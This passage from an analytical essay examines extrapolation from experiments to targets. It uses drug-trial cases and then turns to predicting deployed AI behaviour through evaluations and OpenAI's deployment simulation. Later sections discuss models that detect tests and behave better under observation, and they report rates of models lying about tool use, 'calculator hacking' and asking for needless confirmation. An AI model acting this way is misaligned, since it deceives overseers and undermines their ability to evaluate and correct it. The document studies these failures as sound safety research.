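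Asking such questions might have saved a nutrition programme in Bangladesh. An earlier programme in Tamil Nadu, India, described by Howick and colleagues, gave food and advice to mothers and young children. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged six months to two years. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families there often gave the children the extra food in place of their usual meals, or passed it to others in the household. The programme had trained mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many homes the mother-in-law decided what people ate. The children's biology was presumably the same in both places, so comparing it would not have revealed the problem.

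### Extrapolating without process tracing

The philosopher Francesco Guala regards comparative process tracing as the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but he suggests in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2010) that people may sometimes extrapolate without it. On his account, they reason by analogy, making the experiment as much like the target as they can and checking that the two produce similar patterns of data.

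*Extrapolation of Experimental Results through Analogical Reasoning from Latent Classes* (Van Eersel, Koppenol-Gonzalez and Reiss, 2019) retells Guala's main example. When the US government auctioned leases to drill for oil offshore, companies seemed to pay too much. Economists suspected the *winner's curse*. If nobody knows how much oil a tract holds, the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated it. In a laboratory auction, people bid less when the experimenters gave everyone information about an item's value, as this hypothesis predicts. Records of the real auctions showed a matching pattern, with companies making higher profits on the types of tract about which more was publicly known. Guala takes the match as evidence that the winner's curse affected bidding in both the laboratory and the real auctions.

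Van Eersel and colleagues object that this still relies on a mechanism, because the comparison makes sense only given a theory of how information affects bids. They want a method that works without such a theory, so they propose having a statistical program sort the people in an experiment into groups that respond differently. Researchers then find out what distinguishes the groups and look for the same features in the target. In one study of memory in 210 children, comparing age groups revealed no preference for remembering words or pictures, but the program found five groups that did differ, and membership had little to do with age.

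The method could find differences that researchers would have missed. But it has the same weakness as adjusting for language skill in Pearl and Bareinboim's example of Los Angeles and New York. A feature that identifies the strong responders in the experiment may not identify them in the target, and researchers can't tell whether it will unless they know why it does in the experiment.

Guala's suggestion is still right, and Marie Curie's crystals are a better example of it than oil leases. Chemists could generalise from a few specks without tracing any process because it was well established which properties stay the same within a substance. Toxicologists don't know as reliably which poisons act alike in different species.

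### Drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

Researchers who trace a process incorrectly may be more confident than if they had never tried to trace it. The best-known example in medicine involves heart attack survivors. Many of them have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, reasoning that this would prevent deaths.

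The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The researchers first gave patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and kept only those whose extra beats the drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to take either that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, they stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many of the patients taking them had died.

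| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Died of any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

This is about one additional death for every 22 patients treated. A second trial of moricizine also ended early, after an excess of deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

Because of the way the researchers chose their patients, nobody can blame the result on drugs that failed to act. They had suppressed the extra beats in everyone who entered the trial. But they also slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, and cardiologists now think that in damaged muscle a slowed signal can circle back and set off a fatal rhythm. The drugs therefore had a route to death that bypassed the extra beats:

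$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{drug} \to \text{fewer extra beats} \to \text{fewer deaths (the hope)},\\
&\text{drug} \to \text{slower signal} \to \text{fatal rhythm} \to \text{more deaths}.
\end{aligned}$$

This is the situation that Steel's first condition excludes. Doctors who checked their patients by counting extra beats would have seen steady improvement.

It isn't clear that suppressing the extra beats could help even in the way that was hoped. The beats may be largely a sign of a badly damaged heart, as a low barometer reading is a sign of a storm. In that case, suppressing them would do no more good than pushing up the barometer's needle.

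### TGN1412

In March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412, and two other volunteers received a placebo. The German company TeGenero hoped the antibody would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. The six men given the antibody fell ill within about 90 minutes and were soon in intensive care with several organs failing. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

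Monkeys had received repeated weekly doses of the antibody TGN1412, up to 500 times the human dose per kilogram, without a serious reaction. The company also had a causal reason to trust this result. TGN1412 acts by attaching to CD28, a protein on the surface of white blood cells called T cells, and the part of CD28 outside the cell is the same in those monkeys as in humans.

Scientists at Britain's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control later found that humans and the monkeys differ in which cells carry CD28. One kind of T cell, the effector memory cell, can release large amounts of cytokines, chemical signals that cause inflammation. These cells carry CD28 in humans but not in the monkeys, so TGN1412 could attach to them and set them off only in humans. The company had compared the protein but not the cells that carry it, and testing another thousand monkeys would not have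 revealed the danger.

Steel could say that the company should have compared a later stage by checking whether TGN1412 makes human cells release cytokines. This is good advice, but it would not have been enough, because mixing the dissolved antibody with human blood cells in the usual way produced little response. Scientists saw a large release only when they changed the test, for instance by fixing the antibody to a surface. A company that followed Steel's method with the standard test could therefore have been falsely reassured a second time.

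A different piece of causal reasoning would have given some warning. If *C* is the concentration of an antibody in the blood, and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half of the molecules it attaches itself to, then it occupies a fraction *C*/(*C* + *K*) of them. For TGN1412, *K* is about 1.9 nanomoles per litre. The volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram. For a man of 70 kilograms with 2.5 litres of blood plasma, this gives a concentration of about 18.7 nanomoles per litre, so the antibody would occupy

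$$\frac{18.7}{18.7 + 1.9} \approx 91\%$$

of his CD28. At 500 times the concentration, the figure is almost 100%. The company had divided the monkeys' dose by 500, but this reduced the expected effect on CD28 only from nearly all of it to nine-tenths. To get down to about 9%, it would have had to divide the dose by another hundred.

### The case against relying on mechanisms

Howick and colleagues use CAST and similar cases to argue that mechanisms rarely solve the problem of extrapolation. They give three reasons besides the circle.

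Knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete. Doctors prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness without knowing that it would cause severe birth defects. Steel tells researchers to look for a bottleneck through which every influence on the outcome must pass, but he doesn't explain how they can be sure they have found one.

Researchers also learn about most mechanisms under tightly controlled laboratory conditions, so they have to extrapolate the mechanism itself. In laboratory tests, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. In a clinical study, however, it did not lower the levels of certain steroids in people's blood. The test of dissolved TGN1412 on blood cells failed for a similar reason, but in that case the effect occurred in people and not in the laboratory.

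Finally, Howick and colleagues argue that a mechanism may not behave regularly at all. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes make depression worse. The natural reply is that some unidentified factor explains why the same drug has opposite effects in different people. Howick and colleagues say that this reply assumes determinism, but it doesn't have to. If a drug helps 90% of patients and harms 10%, and nothing distinguishes the two groups beforehand, doctors can still make useful predictions as long as those proportions stay the same. They need to know what would change the proportions, which is a question about mechanisms.

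Howick and colleagues' first two reasons are stronger, and they should make people much less confident in a causal explanation that nobody has checked against outcomes. But Howick and colleagues offer no reliable alternative, and they reject simple induction too. It helps to run trials that admit almost every kind of patient, but some groups and circumstances will always be missing.

Howick and colleagues also accept that knowledge of mechanisms sometimes helps. Aspirin benefits people whose stroke came from a blocked artery and may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, so doctors use a brain scan to decide which trials apply to a patient. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver clears the drug and frail old people have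 weaker livers.

In the benoxaprofen case, a mechanism gives a reason against extrapolating, which Pérez-González and Iranzo think is the main use of mechanisms. Researchers need to find only one important difference between the model and the target to reject an extrapolation, whereas to justify one they have to know that the two are alike at every stage that matters and that nothing else in the target interferes. For example, limonene, a chemical in orange peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats by binding to a protein that humans don't make. Toxicologists who know this can disregard the tumours when assessing the risk to humans, even if they don't understand the rest of the process.

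The asymmetry is real, but Pérez-González and Iranzo overstate it when they say that an extrapolation is hardly ever legitimate once people know of an important difference, even one they understand in detail. If doctors know that old people clear a drug at half the usual rate, they can use the trial's results to choose a lower dose. Whether to call this extrapolation or a new inference is mostly a question of terminology.

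### The Russo-Williamson thesis

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that both sides of this dispute have identified something necessary. They argued that to establish a causal claim in medicine, one normally has to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for possible confounders, and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. Williamson stresses that the details of the mechanism need not be known.

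Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may be due to chance, bias or a confounder that nobody thought of, and finding a mechanism makes these explanations less likely. A mechanism's effect may be cancelled by another mechanism, and a correlation shows the overall result. Exercise, for example, burns calories but can also make people hungry enough to eat them back. In CAST, doctors had a plausible mechanism but no evidence that patients who were randomly assigned the drugs lived longer. By Russo and Williamson's standard, they had not established that the drugs save lives.

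The thesis conflicts with *evidence-based medicine*, a movement that asks doctors to base their decisions on the best available research and ranks types of evidence, with clinical trials near the top. One training guide that Williamson reproduces puts animal and laboratory research below expert opinion. He thinks this is a mistake, and gives mobile phones as an example. Two large studies found that certain cancers were more common among the heaviest users. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) judged the evidence for a mechanism to be weak, considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, and did not conclude that phones cause cancer.

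Hormone therapy is a harder case, because doctors had both a correlation with healthy hearts and a mechanism, and were still wrong. *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis* (Wilde and Parkkinen, 2019) argues that people must establish both the correlation and the mechanism, not just have some evidence of each. On this strict reading of the thesis, the doctors had established neither, because the earlier studies had not dealt with confounding and nobody had ruled out a second mechanism, such as clotting. But a stricter thesis is less help to people who must decide what to do before both are established.

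IARC's own decisions are also a problem for the thesis. The agency classed processed meat as a cause of cancer based on studies in people alone. Wilde and Parkkinen suggest that such studies can be so large and consistent that they also establish that some mechanism exists. This saves the thesis but makes it much less controversial, because a defender of evidence-based medicine could agree that very good clinical studies are sometimes enough.

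Williamson proposes that a correlation in the model supports a correlation in the target if researchers can show that the two have similar mechanisms. As Pérez-González and Iranzo describe the proposal, researchers must also show that nothing in the target masks the mechanism, which requires statistics from the target. Pérez-González and Iranzo object that these statistics are usually scarce, since people extrapolate precisely when they can't study the target directly.

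IARC's classification of benzo[a]pyrene partly answers this problem. The chemical forms when organic material burns incompletely, and is found in tobacco smoke and coal tar. Studies of exposed people were too weak to establish even a correlation with cancer, yet IARC classed it as a human carcinogen in 2009. It causes tumours in mice, rats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks, and IARC also had consistent evidence about the mechanism from both experiments and humans. Wilde and Parkkinen argue that the variety of species makes the extrapolation reliable. A mechanism that operates in animals as different as newts and monkeys is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of one species, so masking in humans is less likely, though still possible. The default policy lacks this support when it relies on rats alone.

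When researchers can't get evidence like this, they may be able to test the target in small steps. Howick and colleagues suggest introducing a treatment slowly and changing it in response to what happens. European regulators adopted a similar approach to risky new drugs after 2006, with lower starting doses and a delay between dosing the first volunteers. TGN1412 returned to human trials under another name. Researchers began with a thousandth of the dose the six men had received and increased it gradually, and the volunteers did not have the same reaction.

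## Predicting deployed AI behaviour by representative sampling

Companies that develop AI systems also have to make predictions about a target they can't test directly. Before releasing a system, they test its behaviour in *evaluations* and use the results to predict how it will behave in *deployment*, when people use it for real tasks. One approach is to make the test cases as much like real use as possible and count how often the system misbehaves. This is still simple enumeration, but the cases are chosen to represent deployment.

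### Why a test score is not a rate

To evaluate a chatbot, testers usually collect a set of *prompts*, the messages it has to answer, and grade its answers. The score depends on the prompts as well as on the chatbot. If $P(h)$ is the share of real conversations that are of kind *h*, and $q(h)$ is the chance that the chatbot misbehaves in one of them, the rate of misbehaviour in deployment is

$$r = \sum_h P(h)\,q(h).$$

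An evaluation with a different mix of prompts replaces $P(h)$ with other weights. As with the transport formula, this can change the total a great deal even if every $q(h)$ is correct.

Testers often choose difficult prompts, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, has a set of "challenging prompts" from real conversations in which its earlier models gave bad answers. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

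A chatbot can improve on provocative prompts while its behaviour in deployment gets worse. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is provocative, and a chatbot misbehaves in 5% of those and in 0.001% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations it misbehaves about six times, five of them under provocation. The next version misbehaves in only 2.5% of provocative conversations but in 0.01% of the others, or about 12.5 times in 100,000. Testers who used only provocative prompts would report that misbehaviour had halved, although its overall rate in deployment had roughly doubled.

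Scores on challenging prompts are also a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report both measures for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The model gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content and 16.9% of those about graphic violence. In ordinary use, it produced about 110 violations per 100,000 answers for sexual content and 14 for violence. The scores were about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and 1,200 times for violence, so dividing scores by a fixed number would not turn them into rates.

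### When the previous version was safe

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates inductive reasoning in safety cases with a model whose two earlier versions people have used safely for over a year. The new version does at least as well on the same standard safety tests, so the developer infers that it is safe too. In another example, a new model counts as safe because it scores as well as ChatGPT and Gemini. Lee and colleagues caution that such arguments are only as good as the coverage and representativeness of the tests, and can't guarantee future behaviour.

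The year of safe use is evidence about the two earlier versions. Using it to predict how a new version will behave is like changing the coin between throws, which Laplace warned against. If we count versions instead of conversations, the record contains only two successes, and Laplace's rule of succession gives the third version a 3/4 chance of being safe.

The benchmarks are meant to fill this gap by showing that the new version is like the old ones, but equal scores show only that the versions behave alike on the benchmarks. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 0% for unsafe answers to challenging prompts about extremism. Williams and colleagues report that in real use these models produced 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 violations per 100,000 answers, respectively. These rates are all low, but nobody could have learned from the scores that GPT-5.4's rate would be more than twice any of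 the others.

The claim that people used the earlier versions safely also needs support, since some harm may have gone unnoticed. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that they often based safety claims on a comparison with a baseline system without stating whether anyone had shown that the baseline was safe. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release.

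A better argument explains why the versions should behave alike. Lee and colleagues describe a diagnostic tool that has the same model and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years, with only a new interface. The developer can point to the model and data checks as shared causes of the tools' behaviour. Even so, a new interface may change what doctors ask the tool or how carefully they read its answers.

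Developers make comparative claims about safety. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, responded to challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published their study in June 2026. Their method, *deployment simulation*, starts from real conversations between people and the previous model. The researchers pick a user's message at random, delete everything after it, and have the unreleased model write a new reply. Another AI model grades the replies, and the proportion it marks as misbehaviour is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to check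 the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and the rest with its three predecessors. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

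The researchers registered their forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 was released, but replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. The model was already in use by then, though nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day. They later corrected two errors in their baselines, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective, so they are weaker evidence.

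### How good the forecasts were

For nine categories, the researchers could also predict from challenging prompts whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. Over the three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six failures were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts predicted no direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. The simulation still did better, though ten cases is a small sample.

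The forecast rates were also close to the real ones on the whole. Williams and colleagues compared them for 60 pairs of category and release and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If something happens 10 times in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 times in 100,000.

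The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts nearly 90 times as often as it gave unsafe answers about self-harm. Any forecast that gets such differences roughly right will have a high correlation with the outcomes. Predicting that GPT-5.4 would repeat GPT-5.2's rates would have given a correlation of about 0.87 across the 20 categories, compared with 0.88 for the simulation.

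### The forecast of no change

A forecast that nothing will change is the most basic form of simple enumeration, since it assumes that the next model will behave as the last one did. Williams and colleagues had predicted that their simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three.

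These are some of the rates, per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast by simulation | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

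The simulation's predictions were closer to the true rates than enumeration's in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They were closer in only three of the nine steadier categories.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecast of no change. It includes only categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5, so that forecast is wrong by at least that much in all of them, and nobody knows before a release which rates will move. Tossing a coin would also give eight or more wins out of 11 about one time in nine.

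Still, a company deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know what will get worse, and a forecast of no change can never show that. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly.

### Why one forecast was so wrong

The simulation's worst error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It predicted that the rate would fall sharply to 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

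The two likely explanations were that people had asked GPT-5.4 different things from what they had asked GPT-5.2, and that the simulated environment differed from the real one. To separate them, Williams and colleagues in effect used Mill's method of difference. They also replayed real conversations between users and GPT-5.4, using GPT-5.4 itself. Because the model and the users' messages were then the same as in deployment, any remaining difference in the rates had to come from the environment or from chance.

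The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had been perfectly realistic, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves real users. They say they have since fixed this.

Tools are a harder problem because a coding agent's behaviour depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When they gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, a third model could no longer tell simulated work from real work better than chance.

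OpenAI has continued to use the method. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any bias common to both would cancel out. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. OpenAI also reports that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Such changes may have improved the method, but they leave less evidence of how accurate its forecasts are.

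### Whom and what the sample leaves out

Williams and colleagues sampled only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For the main forecasts, they left out Temporary Chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, the coding agent Codex, and other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models. People may prefer Temporary Chats for sensitive subjects, and if so, even a large sample could understate some risks. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a similar gap in hiring. Employers mostly see the performance of the people they hired, so a system that predicts that performance well may still be wrong about the sort of applicant they used to reject.

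The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, and everything before that reply comes from the user and the older model. If a new model flatters people a little in every reply and they confide in it more as a result, the simulation captures only one step of this process. This could be one reason it missed a rise in answers that encourage emotional dependence, from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, although the unrealistic environment could also explain it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

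Old conversations are also an imperfect sample of new ones. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was adjusting its models' instructions during these periods, so users were not the only source of variation. When the researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, instead of recent private data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The public data is still useful to outsiders, who can't see OpenAI's data.

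Sampling is least helpful for rare behaviour. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers needed a higher threshold, about 2.86 cases per 100,000, to claim that GPT-5.4 had no *new* kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times in the 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour at the threshold rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, which brings the total chance of missing one to at most 5%.

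The assumption about the audit is the weak point, and there is little evidence for it. The researchers knew of only one new misbehaviour in these releases, calculator hacking, and they found in retrospect that the audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1 came out.

A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If it doesn't appear, we can rule out only rates above about three in a million, by the rule of three. Yet a service handling a billion conversations a day would average 100 such failures daily. OpenAI therefore recommends deployment simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing.

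### From benchmark to law firm

People may need to know more than an accurate rate of bad answers. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a chain of inferences from an AI agent's benchmark score to its capability, and from its capability to its usefulness and safety in deployment. They cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, as not good enough.

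Reynolds argues that such a chain can fail even if the evidence for every step is good. In symbols, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences and $C_2 \circ C_1$ is the combined inference,

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \land \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1).$$

The conclusion of one study has to be the starting point of the next. Reynolds recommends checking this by writing down the system tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period for each study.

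Suppose that a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when it is given the relevant texts, and that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by a research tool built on it. These results don't show that the final memos are reliable, because the tool also has to find the relevant cases itself. In Reynolds's example, it overlooks a decisive case 20% of the time, so a fifth of the memos are defective even though both results are true. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers checked only the citations that appeared in the memos.

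Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Reynolds cites a study by Magesh and colleagues, who found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

Reynolds gives the invented example of an Ontario law firm that wants to use such a tool for two kinds of question. The firm tests the tool on 200 past requests of each kind and will accept it only if the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the memos are defective after a lawyer's review. For questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable, one of the 200 final memos is defective. The upper confidence limit on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the firm can go ahead. When the testers add irrelevant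 cases to the search results, two memos are defective and the limit rises to 3.11%, so the result is inconclusive. For questions about how much notice a dismissed employee should get, 18 memos are defective and the tool fails.

The firm still can't tell whether the benchmark was any good, because testing one tool with one benchmark score doesn't show whether tools with higher scores make fewer mistakes. Its own sample has replaced the benchmark as grounds for the decision. Deployment simulation replaces challenging prompts in much the same way.

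To find out whether a benchmark predicts behaviour in use, researchers have to compare several systems. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating three earlier models' scores on challenging prompts to their real violation rates, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate from its score. For non-violent crime, the forecast was 0.7 violations per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 11.4. The simulation was more accurate than these forecasts in six of the nine categories. Three models are very few for fitting a line, so the benchmark might predict better with a longer series.

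Reynolds also describes a subtler failure, in which the studies fit together perfectly but the combined prediction is still wrong. Two legal tools might each draft 100 memos. The one with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective memos, mostly because it overlooks cases, and reviewers catch 5 of them. The other produces 50, mostly with invented citations, and reviewers catch 49. Overall, reviewers catch 54 of the 60 defective memos, or 90%. Anyone who applies that rate to both tools will expect reviewers to miss 1 defective memo from the better-scoring tool and 5 from the other, but they actually miss 5 from the better-scoring tool and 1 from the other. Separate catch rates for each type of defect would correct the prediction, but someone would have to suspect that the type of defect matters before measuring them.

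## Predicting deployed AI behaviour from its causes

Even a representative sample of conversations represents only the conditions in which it was collected. To predict what an AI system will do in other conditions, developers have to ask why it behaved well in the ones they tested. Usually several explanations fit the same test results but imply different behaviour in new conditions.

### Safe and "saferous"

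*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) adapts Goodman's "grue" puzzle to AI safety. For any condition *E* that holds throughout training but stops holding in deployment, the paper calls a response "saferous" if it is safe while *E* holds and dangerous otherwise. Safe and saferous responses are the same during training, so a developer who trains a system on safe responses has also trained it on saferous ones.

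If a system can behave in $k$ ways in each of $n$ situations, and testers have seen how it behaves in $m$ of them, then $k^{n-m}$ patterns of behaviour fit what they saw. Suppose a chatbot can meet 30 kinds of situation, and it was safe in the 20 that testers tried. If it could be safe or unsafe in each of the other ten, 1,024 patterns fit its test record, and in half of them it is unsafe in the 21st situation. These patterns need not be equally probable, but any reason for preferring some of them has to come from outside the test record.

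The condition *E* can be ordinary. Image classifiers sometimes tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background, which works until a water bird is photographed on land. In Reynolds's legal example, a high benchmark score could mean that a model is good at legal reasoning, good at answering questions when given the relevant texts, or good at recognising questions from familiar sources.

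Ebtekar and colleagues would choose between such hypotheses by favouring those that a short program could produce from information already available. This is a sensible reason to prefer green to grue, but it may be only a weak reason to reject saferous. If a system can already tell tests from real use, "behave well in tests" may take hardly any more code than "behave well".

### One record, two models

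In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far an observer can predict an AI system's choices from its past behaviour alone. They treat the system as if it chooses the best option according to a causal model of the world, but make no claim about what happens inside it.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Imagine that there are five equally common types of patient, and that nobody can tell which type a patient is:

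| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | no | yes |
| 2 | poor | no | yes |
| 3 | poor | yes | no |
| 4 | good | yes | yes |
| 5 | poor | no | no |

Treatment B cures 60% of patients and treatment A cures 40%, so the AI prefers B. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The drug changes nothing for patients of types 1 and 4. The data don't show how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond to either treatment with good blood pressure, so the AI's model of those responses could be almost anything.

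In one possible model, types 3 and 5 would then recover on B, and none of the three on A. In another, all three would recover on A and none on B.

| Patients | Recover on A | Recover on B | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

Both models match the ordinary patients perfectly, so watching the AI treat another million of them would not reveal which model it has.

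### What an observer can rule out

Bellot and colleagues prove a theorem about when the record does exclude a choice. The simplest case is one in which the treatment does not affect blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patient. Let *p* be the share of observed patients whose blood pressure was already good, and let *g* be B's advantage over A in recovery rate among them. Those patients contribute *pg* to B's overall advantage. The others could all favour A or all favour B, so once everyone takes the second drug, the advantage that the AI's model gives to B must lie between

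$$pg - (1-p) \quad\text{and}\quad pg + (1-p).$$

The observer can rule out A only if the lower limit is above zero, so *pg* must exceed 1 − *p*. In the example, *p* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.5, so B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Since *g* can't be more than 1, the observer can't rule out a choice unless more than half of the observed patients already had the condition. If 90% of them had it, B would need an advantage of just over 11 percentage points for the observer to rule out A.

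If a condition was never present in the tests, *p* = 0, the limits are −1 and 1, and the record rules out nothing. The toll-keeper is in this position when someone asks him about frost.

This result assumes that the AI always picks the best option according to its model, that its model is right about the effects of every choice in the tested environment, that the observer can measure what the AI is trying to maximise, and that the AI knows what has changed. Weakening these assumptions makes prediction harder. Suppose the AI maximises its own idea of health, which is guaranteed to agree with recovery in only 90% of cases where patients recover. The lower limit for B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nobody knows how the AI's goal relates to recovery, or if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any choice.

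The theorem still leaves room for prediction, because it allows for every model that fits the data, however contrived, and gives none of them a probability. A doctor with good reason to think that the second drug works like naturally good blood pressure could predict that the AI will choose B. Bellot and colleagues also show that the limits narrow when the observer has seen the AI in several environments or knows something about the causal structure behind the data. Testing in new environments or learning about the causal structure is a better use of a tester's time than collecting more cases of the same kind.

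### Evaluation awareness

Frost was a cause missing from the toll-keeper's record. AI testers can have the opposite problem, a cause present in their tests but absent in use. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys evidence that the most advanced models can detect tests and behave differently as a result. Testing such models is like measuring traffic speeds next to a visible speed camera, where the measurements are accurate but a poor guide to how people drive a mile further on.

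Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share *q* of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, testers will observe misbehaviour at the rate

$$(1-a)\,q.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *q* when it does not suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. If evaluators observe misbehaviour in 1% of tests, *q* is 5% if the model recognises 80% of the tests, and 20% if it recognises 95% of them. If it recognises them all, evaluators will observe no misbehaviour, whatever the value of *q*. So when a new model misbehaves less in tests than the old one, it may have improved, or it may just be better at recognising tests.

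Testers can get some idea of *a* from a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may notice tests more often than it mentions them. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra before its release, concluded that this limited the value of its test results. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that being able to monitor a model's reasoning "has no good substitute now".

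A model can also mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Testers could compare the cases in which it mentioned a test with those in which it didn't, but the comparison is confounded because a contrived scenario is easier to recognise and may also be more likely to prompt misbehaviour.

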